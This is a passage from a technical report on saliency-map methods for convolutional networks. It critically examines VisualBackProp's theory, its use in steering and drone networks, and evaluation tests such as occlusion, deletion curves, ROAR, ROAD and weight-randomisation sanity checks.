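VisualBackProp calculates something else, and the paper's Theorem 1 states exactly what:

φ_VBP(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ over paths P of Π over connections e in P of aₑ

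where c is the same constant for every pixel. The theorem follows directly from the algorithm. Averaging the feature maps amounts to summing over the paths through all of them, up to a constant, and the repeated multiplication yields the products. A path that runs into an inactive neuron contributes zero in both formulas.

The theorem correctly establishes what the algorithm computes, but not whether that is close to φ. Multiplying every connection's factor by w/(a + b) turns the second formula into the first. According to Remark 1 in the paper, the gap between the formulas is small in practice because small filters connect each neuron to few others, so there are few paths. On this reasoning, VisualBackProp approximates the true contributions well.

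This reasoning is wrong. Even if there were only one path, the formulas would differ at each connection by a factor of w/(a + b), which doesn't depend on the filter size. The factor is 0.5/5 = 0.1 in the example above, but 2, twenty times as large, for a connection with a weight of 2 into a neuron that receives 1 in total. The networks that Bojarski and colleagues used also have many paths. NetSVF has only 3 × 3 filters, but it has ten convolutional layers with between 32 and 128 feature maps each. Based on those layer sizes, an average pixel has about 10²⁴ paths to the last layer, including those through inactive neurons.

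A footnote makes the more cautious suggestion that φ might rise almost steadily with VisualBackProp's score, but leaves the question to future work. If φ does rise this way, the mask would at least rank the pixels correctly.

Leaving out the weights also loses their signs, which is a worse problem than errors of scale. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the products that VisualBackProp adds up are all zero or positive. In φ, a path through a negative weight counts against the activation it leads to and can cancel a path through a positive weight, but VisualBackProp counts both paths as support.

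### A red pixel that makes no difference

A two-pixel example, invented for this report, shows how far the two formulas can diverge. The image has one pure red pixel and one pure green pixel, each with brightness 1. The network's first layer has three single-pixel filters, which produce the feature maps h1 = 2·red, h2 = 2·red and h3 = green. The second layer has one filter, which sums h1 − h2 + h3 over both pixels to give the output. There are no biases.

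| | Red pixel | Green pixel |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the three maps | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Output if this pixel turns black | 1 | 0 |
| Flow contribution φ | 0 | 1 |
| VisualBackProp score before rescaling | 4/3 | 1/3 |

With both pixels present, the output is (2 − 2 + 0) + (0 − 0 + 1) = 1. Turning the red pixel black leaves it at 1, because h1 and h2 always cancel. Turning the green pixel black reduces it to 0, so the output depends entirely on the green pixel.

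VisualBackProp enlarges the output's activation of 1 to cover both pixels, which gives (1, 1), and multiplies it by the averages. The red pixel scores four times as high as the green one. The flow formula correctly gives the red pixel zero, because the pixel's two paths contribute 1 · 2 · 1 and 1 · 2 · (−1), which cancel. Gradient times input also gives it zero. So does Grad-CAM when applied to the three hidden maps, since it weights them by 1, −1 and 1 before adding them.

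The filters in this network are about as small as possible, and each pixel has only three paths, so the network meets the conditions of Remark 1 as well as it could. VisualBackProp still reverses the order of the pixels, so the footnote's suggestion also doesn't hold in general.

Exact cancellation like this is contrived and would be surprising in a trained network. Partial cancellation should be common, because trained filters contain negative weights, as any edge detector must. The VisualBackProp paper gives no numerical comparison of φ with φ_VBP on any network, so it does not establish how much cancellation distorts the masks of a real steering network. The mask also does not distinguish a cue that pulls the car to the left from one that pulls it to the right.

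### What the masks showed on the road

For their main experiment, Bojarski and colleagues used a driving data set from Udacity, an online education company. They kept the images from the centre camera taken at more than 5 metres per second, converted them to greyscale and cropped them to the lower part of the view. That left 210,000 images with matching steering wheel angles. They used the first 190,000 for training and the last 20,000 for testing. They trained two networks, NetSVF and NetHVF, for 32 epochs each to predict the angle. NetHVF's images cover about twice the vertical field of view of NetSVF's, at a lower resolution.

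They drew masks for a single input image after 0.1, 0.5, 1, 4, 16 and 32 epochs. Early in training the highlighted regions had no clear relation to the task, but they gradually settled on the lane markings. Unlike in Zeiler and Fergus's pictures of training, the image stayed the same throughout, so the change in the mask must have come from the weights. This shows that the mask depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, at least for the one image shown for each network.

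On the test images, the masks mostly highlighted lane markings. Where shadows fell across the road, they marked the lines only between the shadows. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left marking disappeared and the highlighted region moved to the right marking. The masks left out horizontal lines painted across the road, which are useless for steering. The network's only training signal was the steering angle, so nothing in its training explicitly labelled those lines as irrelevant. They are as sharp and bright as lane markings, so a method that merely traced edges would have highlighted them too. As with Zeiler and Fergus's grass picture, the omission is therefore better evidence than the highlighting that the method shows what the network uses.

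In one example of using the masks for debugging, NetHVF's prediction for a frame from a sharp turn was wrong by 20.74 degrees, and the mask had highlighted poor cues. Bojarski and colleagues say this demonstrates a correlation between large errors and poor cues. One frame can't demonstrate a correlation, and other examples in the paper fit the idea less well. In another set of frames, the mask highlighted other cars instead of the lane markings, with errors from 0.72 to 7.72 degrees. A proper test would have compared the errors with ratings of the cues in a large sample of the 20,000 test masks, made by people who didn't know the errors.

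PilotNet's masks also looked sensible. Bojarski and colleagues report that they highlighted lane lines and the bases of other cars, but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. They highlighted parked cars on a street without markings, and the grass at the edge of another road. One mask highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that, to the engineers' knowledge, was not in the training data. Beyond inspecting the masks, the engineers shifted the highlighted pixels sideways and recorded how far the steering followed.

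The most solid result in the VisualBackProp paper is the method's speed advantage over LRP, its main point of comparison. On a laptop graphics chip, VisualBackProp took an average of 2.0 milliseconds per mask, while LRP took 24.6, about twelve times as long. A camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so on that chip LRP would have used three quarters of the time, leaving only a quarter for the network to compute the steering.

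The claim that the two methods produce very similar masks is weaker, because Bojarski and colleagues judged the similarity by eye. They explain that the quality of a visualisation is hard to measure and that no standardised measure exists. They were right that there was no standard, but other measures were available. They had chosen LRP as the competitor because it did best in an intervention test by Samek and colleagues, and could have applied the same test to VisualBackProp. They could also have quantified the agreement by computing a simple correlation between the two masks over the whole test set.

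Agreement with LRP would be only indirect evidence anyway. Two masks may both highlight lane markings because the network relies on them, or because they are the most conspicuous lines on an otherwise plain road. The examples with traffic signs and ImageNet photographs have the same limitation, since the object stands out in most such pictures. According to the paper's abstract, the evaluation shows the "plausibility" of the approach, which is accurate if plausibility means that the masks look reasonable to people, as opposed to being faithful to what the network uses.

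### Changing the recipe

Other researchers soon altered the algorithm. *Deep Steering* (2017), an early study from outside NVIDIA, used a version that adds the average map back in after each multiplication. In the strip example, this would turn 0, 2, 4, 6, 0 into 0, 4, 5, 8, 0. With addition, strong activity in a shallow layer can survive even where the deeper layers are inactive. The masks highlighted lane markings, nearby vehicles and the silhouette of a valley. The network may have used the skyline to judge the direction of the road, or the added maps may have preserved a strong edge that multiplication would have removed.

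*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) applied VisualBackProp to a self-driving wheelchair, found the masks blurred, and tried two changes. Normalisation made the highlighted regions clearer, which made it easier to attribute a stop to the stop sign. The other change took into account the fully connected layers, which VisualBackProp ordinarily omits. It made the mask slightly blurrier, but where the ordinary version had highlighted a whole shelf to the right of the wheelchair, the modified one highlighted only its upper right part. This is a small demonstration that the omitted layers matter. The study preferred the modified masks because they were clearer and looked natural, but that doesn't establish which version was more faithful.

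### Training a network to produce a chosen mask

Bisla and Choromanska (2018), in *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs*, used the method during training. VisualBackProp consists of averages, deconvolutions and multiplications, which can all be ordinary network layers, so they built it into the network and trained the network to produce masks that matched a given outline of the object. They call these outlines, which are available only during training, "privileged information".

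They added a second penalty to the usual one for wrong labels. In what they call full focus, the penalty is the total difference between the mask and the outline, so the network has to highlight the whole object and nothing else. In half focus, the penalty counts only what the mask highlights outside the outline, so the network may concentrate on any part of the object.

The table gives their main results. Average precision measures how well a network ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, and 1 is perfect. The melanoma score is the probability that the network ranks a random melanoma above a random lesion of another kind.

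| Task | Ordinary training | Half focus | Full focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC photographs, 20 classes (mean average precision) | 0.858 | 0.882 | 0.863 |
| ImageNet detection, 200 classes (mean average precision) | 0.260 | 0.287 | 0.248 |
| Skin lesions (melanoma score) | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.815 |

Half focus helped on all three tasks. On the PASCAL photographs it helped most where the ordinary network was weak. The score for potted plants rose from 0.543 to 0.652, while the score for cats, already 0.969, hardly changed. Full focus did worse than ordinary training on ImageNet, where only rectangular boxes were available, not outlines. Bisla and Choromanska attribute this to the boxes, which forced the network to highlight background in the corners. The gains on skin lesions are small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

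These gains don't establish that an ordinary network's mask shows what the network relied on, because penalising the mask can improve accuracy either way. The mask is a product of feature maps, so penalising it also penalises the activations. Training then weakens the feature maps over the background, and later layers receive less input from there.

The procedure also means that a mask highlighting the object is no longer evidence that the network uses the right features, because the network was trained to produce such a mask. A deep unit located over the object receives signals from a wide area around it, so the network can keep the penalty low and still respond to the background.

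### Drones and small steering networks

Much of the later use comes from a group in Vienna and at MIT that builds very small recurrent networks, which carry information from one frame to the next. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) cite VisualBackProp and present a steering system in which 19 neurons with 253 connections turn 32 image features into a steering command. Hasani told AIhub, in *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), that the networks focus on the curbside and the horizon, and that this behaviour is unique among AI systems. PilotNet's masks had highlighted the edges of the road three years earlier, so the focus on the curbside is less unusual than he suggests.

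Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) explicitly use VisualBackProp in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained drones to fly to a target, such as a red camping chair, from recordings of a human pilot in a wood, then tested them in places that looked quite different. Every drone used a CNN of the same design to process images and one of six kinds of recurrent network to control the flight. Two of the six were "liquid" networks, whose neurons respond faster or slower depending on their input. On a brick patio with other chairs as distractions, the better liquid network reached the target in 67.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 27.5% for an LSTM, a widely used older type of recurrent network.

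Chahine and colleagues applied VisualBackProp to the CNN and found that the masks picked out the chair more clearly from the start of the flight when the controller was a liquid network than when it was another type. The comparison makes some sense because each CNN was trained together with its controller, so differences between the CNNs reflect how each type of controller affected what they learned. But the masks contain nothing from the controller itself, including its memory of earlier frames.

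Chahine and colleagues saw the LSTM drone fail to reach the chair in two flights, even though its mask highlighted the chair. They suggest that the cause was either a distraction in the scene or a mismatch between what the CNN detected and what the recurrent network had learned to use. A viewer who had only the mask would have expected a successful flight. Similarly, data augmentation (training on artificially altered images) greatly improved the masks of all the networks but did not make them fly reliably in new surroundings.

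In another task, the mask became part of the control system. The drone had to visit several chairs in turn, while a program tracked the largest bright patch in the mask. Once the patch was big enough to indicate a distance of about 2 metres, the program took over, flew the drone 1.6 metres upwards so that the chair left the view, and handed control back to the network. One liquid network completed the three-chair course in 14 of 20 attempts. In a variant where the drone turned by 120 degrees after each chair, it went round a triangle of chairs four times before the researchers stopped it. The program only needed the mask to locate the chair, which it evidently did well, so the success is little evidence that the mask faithfully explains the network's commands. MIT's *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* describes Air-Guardian, a related system that combines liquid networks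 with VisualBackProp and compares where the pilot and the machine direct their attention.

Farsang and Grosu were still using VisualBackProp in 2026, in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*. They compared several types of 19-neuron recurrent network on a lane-keeping task in summer and winter scenery. They drew masks for the same frames with and without random noise, then measured the similarity of each pair with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. They used 1,600 pairs for each season and three training runs for each type of network, which makes this a much larger and more systematic comparison than the hand-picked frames of 2016. The masks were most stable for the networks that build on a model of chemical synapses, and Farsang and Grosu count this in favour of those networks' interpretability.

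Stability is useful in a controller, but it is separate from faithfulness. A method that drew the same blob in the middle of every frame would score a perfect 1 for stability. If noise makes a network lose the lane marking and steer by something else, a faithful mask should change.

In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted PilotNet from American to Australian roads and used integrated gradients instead, which also take the fully connected layers into account. They excluded the sky, trees and other surroundings, then measured how much of the saliency was left of the lane, in it and right of it. Training on mirror-image American footage put 75% of the saliency on the left, the side they wanted the network to use, yet that model had by far the largest steering error of the four they compared. The best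 model, which was then trained on Australian footage, had 53% on the left.

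## Changing the image to see whether a highlighted region matters

A mask that highlights a lane marking suggests that the network steers by it. If so, moving the marking in the image should change the steering command, and moving the rest of the scene should change it much less. Looking at the mask can't show whether this is true. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recommends above all that researchers state specific hypotheses and test them in ways that could prove them false, and it warns about the allure of visualisations.

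Changing the image is a controlled experiment. The same network processes the original and an altered copy, so any difference in the output must come from the alteration. Sarpong and Commey distinguish such causal effects from the scores that most saliency methods compute, which have a causal meaning only under assumptions that are rarely stated. The effect is still hard to interpret, because covering a dog's face with a grey square both removes the face and adds a grey square.

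### Covering part of a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square over the image and ran the network again at each position, recording the most probable label and the probability of the correct class. They also recorded the total activity of the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Researchers use the term "occlusion sensitivity" for the resulting map of how much the probability drops at each position.

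One of the three published examples was a photograph of a Pomeranian and a ball. When a square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The activity of the strongest feature map also fell, and the deconvnet picture of that map showed the dog's face.

In the other two examples, the deconvnet picture of the strongest feature map was a poor guide to the classification. In a photograph of a car, the map responded to the text on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In a photograph with several objects, the strongest map responded to faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explain that the classifier uses many feature maps. A very active map can still have little influence on a class, because its influence also depends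 on the weights in the layers above.

Zeiler and Fergus say the test also validates their other deconvnet visualisations, because the feature map's activity dropped when the square covered the region that appeared in the picture. The drop supports the picture's location. It cannot confirm the details that the deconvnet draws inside the region, some of which come from the switches, because a plain crop of the photograph around the same spot would have passed the test equally well. The test also covers only the strongest map of the top convolutional layer in three photographs, whereas the pictures it is supposed to validate come from layers 2 to 5. A more demanding test would have used the map that seemed to respond to background grass. If its picture is right, covering the grass should remove the map's activity, and covering the objects in front should leave it almost unchanged.

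Occlusion can also miss a region that matters. Suppose a network recognises a car if it detects at least one wheel. Covering only one wheel leaves the probability high, so the map shows both wheels as irrelevant, although covering both would change the answer. A larger square is more likely to cover both wheels but locates them less precisely.

### Covering the same part of five dogs

In another experiment, Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of images to study the network's internal features. A CNN has no built-in mechanism for matching the left eye of one dog to the left eye of another. To test whether the network had learned such correspondences anyway, they took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each.

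For each photograph, they subtracted the layer's feature values after covering part of the image from the values before, and kept only the sign of each difference. They then compared the signs between photographs. Suppose that covering the left eye lowers feature A and raises B in two photographs, but leaves C unchanged in one and lowers it in the other. The signs disagree for one feature in three, so the score is 0.33. A low score means that covering the left eye has much the same effect on the features across dogs.

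| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, the eyes and nose scored clearly lower than random regions, and Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7, a fully connected layer, the gap almost disappeared. They suggest that the upper layers may mainly be distinguishing between breeds.

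The layer 5 result is suggestive, but five photographs give only ten pairs to compare. Position may also explain part of the gap. Layer 5 features still depend on where things are in the image, and in photographs of dogs facing the camera the left eyes are probably in similar places. If the random regions were in different places in each photograph, covering them would have changed different features for that reason alone. Covering the same arbitrary position in all five photographs would have been a better control.

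### Moving the lane markings

An object classifier should give the same answer when the object moves. Zeiler and Fergus shifted five photographs step by step and found that the probability of the true class was stable. A steering network's output should instead change in proportion to the shift, since a lane that appears further to the left requires a different steering command. Bojarski and colleagues used this expected response to test the masks that VisualBackProp produced for PilotNet.

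They marked every pixel where the mask exceeded a threshold, then extended the marked regions by 30 pixels, because units in the deeper layers respond to a wide area of the image. They treated everything else as background. Then they shifted sideways only the marked regions, only the background, or the whole image. They did this for 200 images and a range of distances, and plotted the median change in the steering command.

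Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering linearly with the distance shifted, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues concluded that their method finds the most important regions for steering.

This is better evidence than any of the displayed masks. The mask leaves out the fully connected layers, which the steering command passes through, so the prediction could easily have failed. Shifting the whole image is also a sensible comparison, because PilotNet's training data included images that simulated a car away from the centre of its lane, paired with the steering command that would bring it back.

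However, the experiment has no control region of equal size. Extending a single pixel by 30 pixels in every direction produces a patch about 61 pixels across, and Bojarski and colleagues do not report how much of each image the marked regions covered. They say they chose the 30 pixels "empirically" but give no criterion. If they chose the figure because it gave a strong steering response, that choice partly determined the result.

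A simpler explanation for the background's weak effect is that much of a road scene is plain asphalt and sky, and shifting a plain surface sideways hardly changes any pixels. An edge detector that used no information from PilotNet would also mark the lane lines and kerbs, and might have passed the same test. Shifting the regions marked by such a detector, extended by the same 30 pixels, would have shown how much VisualBackProp adds. The experiment shows that the broad regions around the highlights contain most of what PilotNet steers by, but it can't confirm the fine detail of the masks, because the extension blurs it.

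### Deletion and insertion curves

To tell which of two saliency methods is better, researchers need a score they can average over thousands of images, not just Zeiler and Fergus's three photographs. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such scores, building on earlier tests that removed pixels in order of importance.

Deletion blacks out the original image's pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the experimenter runs the network again and plots the probability of its original answer against the fraction of pixels removed. If the map found the pixels that matter, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the experimenter removes a quarter of the pixels at each step. With one map, the probability falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, which gives an area of 0.21. With another, it falls to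 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which gives an area of 0.51.

Insertion starts with a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good map, the probability rises early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

RISE is itself a saliency method, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average class probability over the trials that left it visible. With ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, it had the best average deletion score on ImageNet photographs, 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding square like Zeiler and Fergus's. RISE also scored best on insertion, and on both tests with a second network. The sliding square came last in all four comparisons, perhaps because it covers only one place at a time and so misses evidence that occurs twice. But RISE had an advantage on deletion, because that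 test blacks out pixels, as RISE does when making its maps.

The choice of filling affects the scores in other ways. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region restored onto a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier, so they used blur for insertion. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

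The two curves can also favour different maps. In the experiments in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. The paper's reason for preferring deletion is that it starts close to a real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from a real one, in this case pure black. However, the paper's own method also did best on deletion.

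### Retraining on damaged images

Blacking out pixels can lower the probability simply because the altered image is so unusual. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so the drop to 0.5% happened mostly because the images were so unusual.

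Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The experimenter computes a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall a lot. They repeated this for several fractions of removed pixels, with five training runs each, on ImageNet and on data sets of birds and food.

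They first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They removed features in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When the model was retrained, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

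On the photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than removing pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter that doesn't use the network. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were removed, while with Grad-CAM's maps it fell noticeably.

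These results count against the methods only if ROAR measures faithfulness, and it may not, because retraining replaces the network under study. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow, so ROAR removes it. The new network can then learn to recognise the animals' muzzles instead and be just as accurate, which gives the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different one and that duplicated information can keep accuracy high. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. That is plausible, but a result with no fall is harder to interpret. The map may be wrong, or it may correctly mark one of several cues that would each have been enough.

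### Filling the gaps less conspicuously

A retrained network can also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map marks an aeroplane precisely, removing those pixels leaves an aeroplane-shaped hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested how much the holes reveal by training a network on CIFAR-10 with only the black-and-white pattern of removed pixels as input. With patterns from one version of integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. ROAR can therefore penalise a map for outlining the object well.

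They proposed filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones get 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1. If the side neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the filled pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, a computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. Adding a little random noise then makes it harder for a network to recognise the filled pixels.

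Rong and colleagues judged the filling by whether it made different versions of the test agree. The test should rank eight saliency methods in roughly the same order whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. The correlation between these two rankings was −0.01 with a constant colour and 0.61 with the new filling. The correlations between rankings with and without retraining also rose, from 0.15 and 0.09 for the two orders of removal to 0.84 and 0.94. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the result ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

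The new filling also changed how the maps ranked. Among four maps based on integrated gradients, the ordinary SmoothGrad version had come last when the most important pixels were removed first. It now came first, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done so well for Hooker and colleagues, came third and last. The data set was different, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that we can conclude little from a single ranking. Agreement between versions of a test doesn't prove accuracy either, since they may share a bias.

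Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found such a bias in both ROAR and ROAD. Processing a map without using the network cannot add information about the network, so they tested whether blurring maps changed their scores. They tried two types of blur on 81 combinations of three data sets, nine kinds of map and three fractions of removed pixels. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 74 or 76 of the combinations, depending on the type of blur, and the ROAD score in 76 or 78.

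Blurring may make the useful part of a gradient map easier to read by removing noise. But that can't explain another comparison, in which Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using any map. Retrained networks still reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle of the same area. By the logic of ROAR, the rectangle is a much better explanation, although neither choice depends on the network. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tend to remove whole objects.

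Song and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which an image has two pixels and only the left one reveals the class. One map marks whichever pixel is important to a given model, which is sometimes the left and sometimes the right. Another always marks the left pixel, so it contains no information about the model. This second map still gets the better score, because removing the pixel it marks always removes the information about the class. ROAR therefore gives higher scores to maps that mark where the data contain information about the label, which may not be the part of the image a particular network uses.

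### Four ways to remove part of a breast scan

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, showed that the choice of filling still matters a great deal in medical imaging. They tested seven saliency methods on 116 breast MRI scans, using a network that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The network, a vision transformer, divides each slice into patches and uses learned "attention" weights to set how much each patch draws on the others.

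They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing patches. Three replaced a patch with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan. The black and white values lay ten standard deviations from the mean, outside the range of intensities in the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the intensities alone and stops the network from using the patch. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights with gradients across the layers.

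| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method was clearly better than removing patches at random, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. This is probably because black patches disrupt the network so much that the order of removal hardly matters. With attention masking, HiResCAM easily beat the random order, so a hospital that tested it only with black patches would have dismissed it as useless.

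Poolpol and colleagues also report that which of the two best methods ranks first depends on the filling. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two methods differ by at most 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap in every column. They regard attention masking as the most principled choice, and it separated the methods most clearly from chance. But a network trained on complete scans may also behave oddly when half the patches are masked.

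The maps' scores did not match their appearance. On a malignant scan shown in the study, Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse than those of the other class-specific methods, which all highlighted the lesion. Yet Grad-CAM had the highest insertion score over the whole test set and tied for the lowest deletion score. Given Song and colleagues' findings on blurred maps, the diffuseness itself may explain some of that success, but the study did not test this.

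The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that this does not invalidate the comparison, because a faithful map should show what a network uses even when the network is wrong. They are right in principle, but they also say that the methods might rank differently on stronger models.

They also warn that deletion puts maps that are the same for every class at a disadvantage, because it measures the probability of one class and so favours methods that use that class's gradient. Under attention masking, a map made from the last layer's attention weights scored 0.407, much worse than Grad-CAM's 0.336 (lower is better). When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its score worsened to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's lead had therefore come from targeting a specific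 class. VisualBackProp's masks also ignore the class, so a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM's on an image classifier would not by itself show that they misrepresented what the network used.

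## Randomising weights and labels: the sanity checks of Adebayo et al.

Deletion and insertion curves change the photograph and leave the network alone, but the altered photograph looks unnatural, which always complicates the result. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) instead kept the photograph and removed what the network had learned, either by replacing its trained weights with random numbers or by retraining it on shuffled labels. When they drew the saliency maps again, those from some popular methods had hardly changed.

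One of the networks Adebayo et al. tested estimated a child's age in months from an X-ray of the skeleton. In the published example, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for the trained network and for a copy whose weights were all random. A radiologist using the map to check which bones the trained network relied on would have seen almost the same map from an untrained one.

### What an unchanged map rules out

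If a saliency map stays the same after the network's weights are randomised, its content must come from the photograph, the network's architecture or the rules of the saliency method, so the map cannot explain what the network learned.

For example, the function f = 3x₁ − 2x₂ from the first section has the gradient map (3, −2). If we replace the weights with −1 and 4, the map becomes (−1, 4), as it should. A method that returned the brightness of each pixel would give (1, 4) at the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 for both functions, so we couldn't use it to tell them apart.

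Adebayo and colleagues argue more generally that every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its maps unchanged. An invariance that conflicts with the task is a reason to reject the method. For example, a method whose maps don't depend on the model's weights is no use for debugging the model, even if it serves some other purpose well.

Even a network with random weights can produce useful features. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), cites an experiment in which a simple classifier using features from an untrained CNN misread only 2% of handwritten digits. A map that stays the same when the weights are randomised may therefore still show something about the architecture, and may even be accurate. If the trained and random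 networks are both most sensitive to pixels along a dog's outline, a correct sensitivity map will show that outline for both, so the user cannot learn from it what training added.

A map that changes under randomisation proves much less than one that stays the same. A program that outputs new random noise each time would pass, and Binder and colleagues (2022) found that maps made of noise easily score highly on this kind of test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier called HiT, reports that the maps changed a lot, and concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because a map may depend heavily on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

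### Destroying the weights from the top down

The largest experiment used Inception v3, a Google image classifier whose five best guesses include the correct class for 93.9% of ImageNet test photographs. Adebayo and colleagues re-initialised the layer that produces the class scores and drew the saliency map. They then re-initialised the block of layers below it as well and redrew the map, continuing this way down to the first layer. This cascading randomisation took 17 phases. In each block, they replaced the weights, the biases and the variables of batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network.

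The meaning of an unchanged map depends on the phase. After the first phase, the class scores are random mixtures of features, so the network should be right about once in a thousand photographs. But the features are intact, from edge detectors to those that respond to birds. A map that looks the same may be showing those features, although it no longer has a meaningful class score to explain. After the last phase, there are no learned features left for a map to show.

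In a separate experiment, Adebayo et al. re-initialised one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in all the others, to find out which layers a map depends on.

They also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. One was a CNN with two convolutional layers, which classified 99.2% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The other was a multilayer perceptron, a network of only fully connected layers, which reached 98.7%. The perceptron has no sliding filters, so if the outline of a digit survives in its maps, convolution cannot be the reason.

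The random weights came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve without its tails. Weights from a uniform distribution gave the same results, so the outcome does not seem to depend on the choice of distribution.

### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps using four numerical measures, because comparing them only by eye would have been open to the same objection as inspecting a single map.

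Two of the measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the rankings agree. It runs from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. One version keeps the signs of the scores and the other ranks their absolute values. Suppose three pixels score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.1 before randomisation and −0.9, 0.5 and −0.1 afterwards. The correlation is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signs. Evidence for the class has become evidence against it and vice versa, but a heat map that leaves out the signs looks the same.

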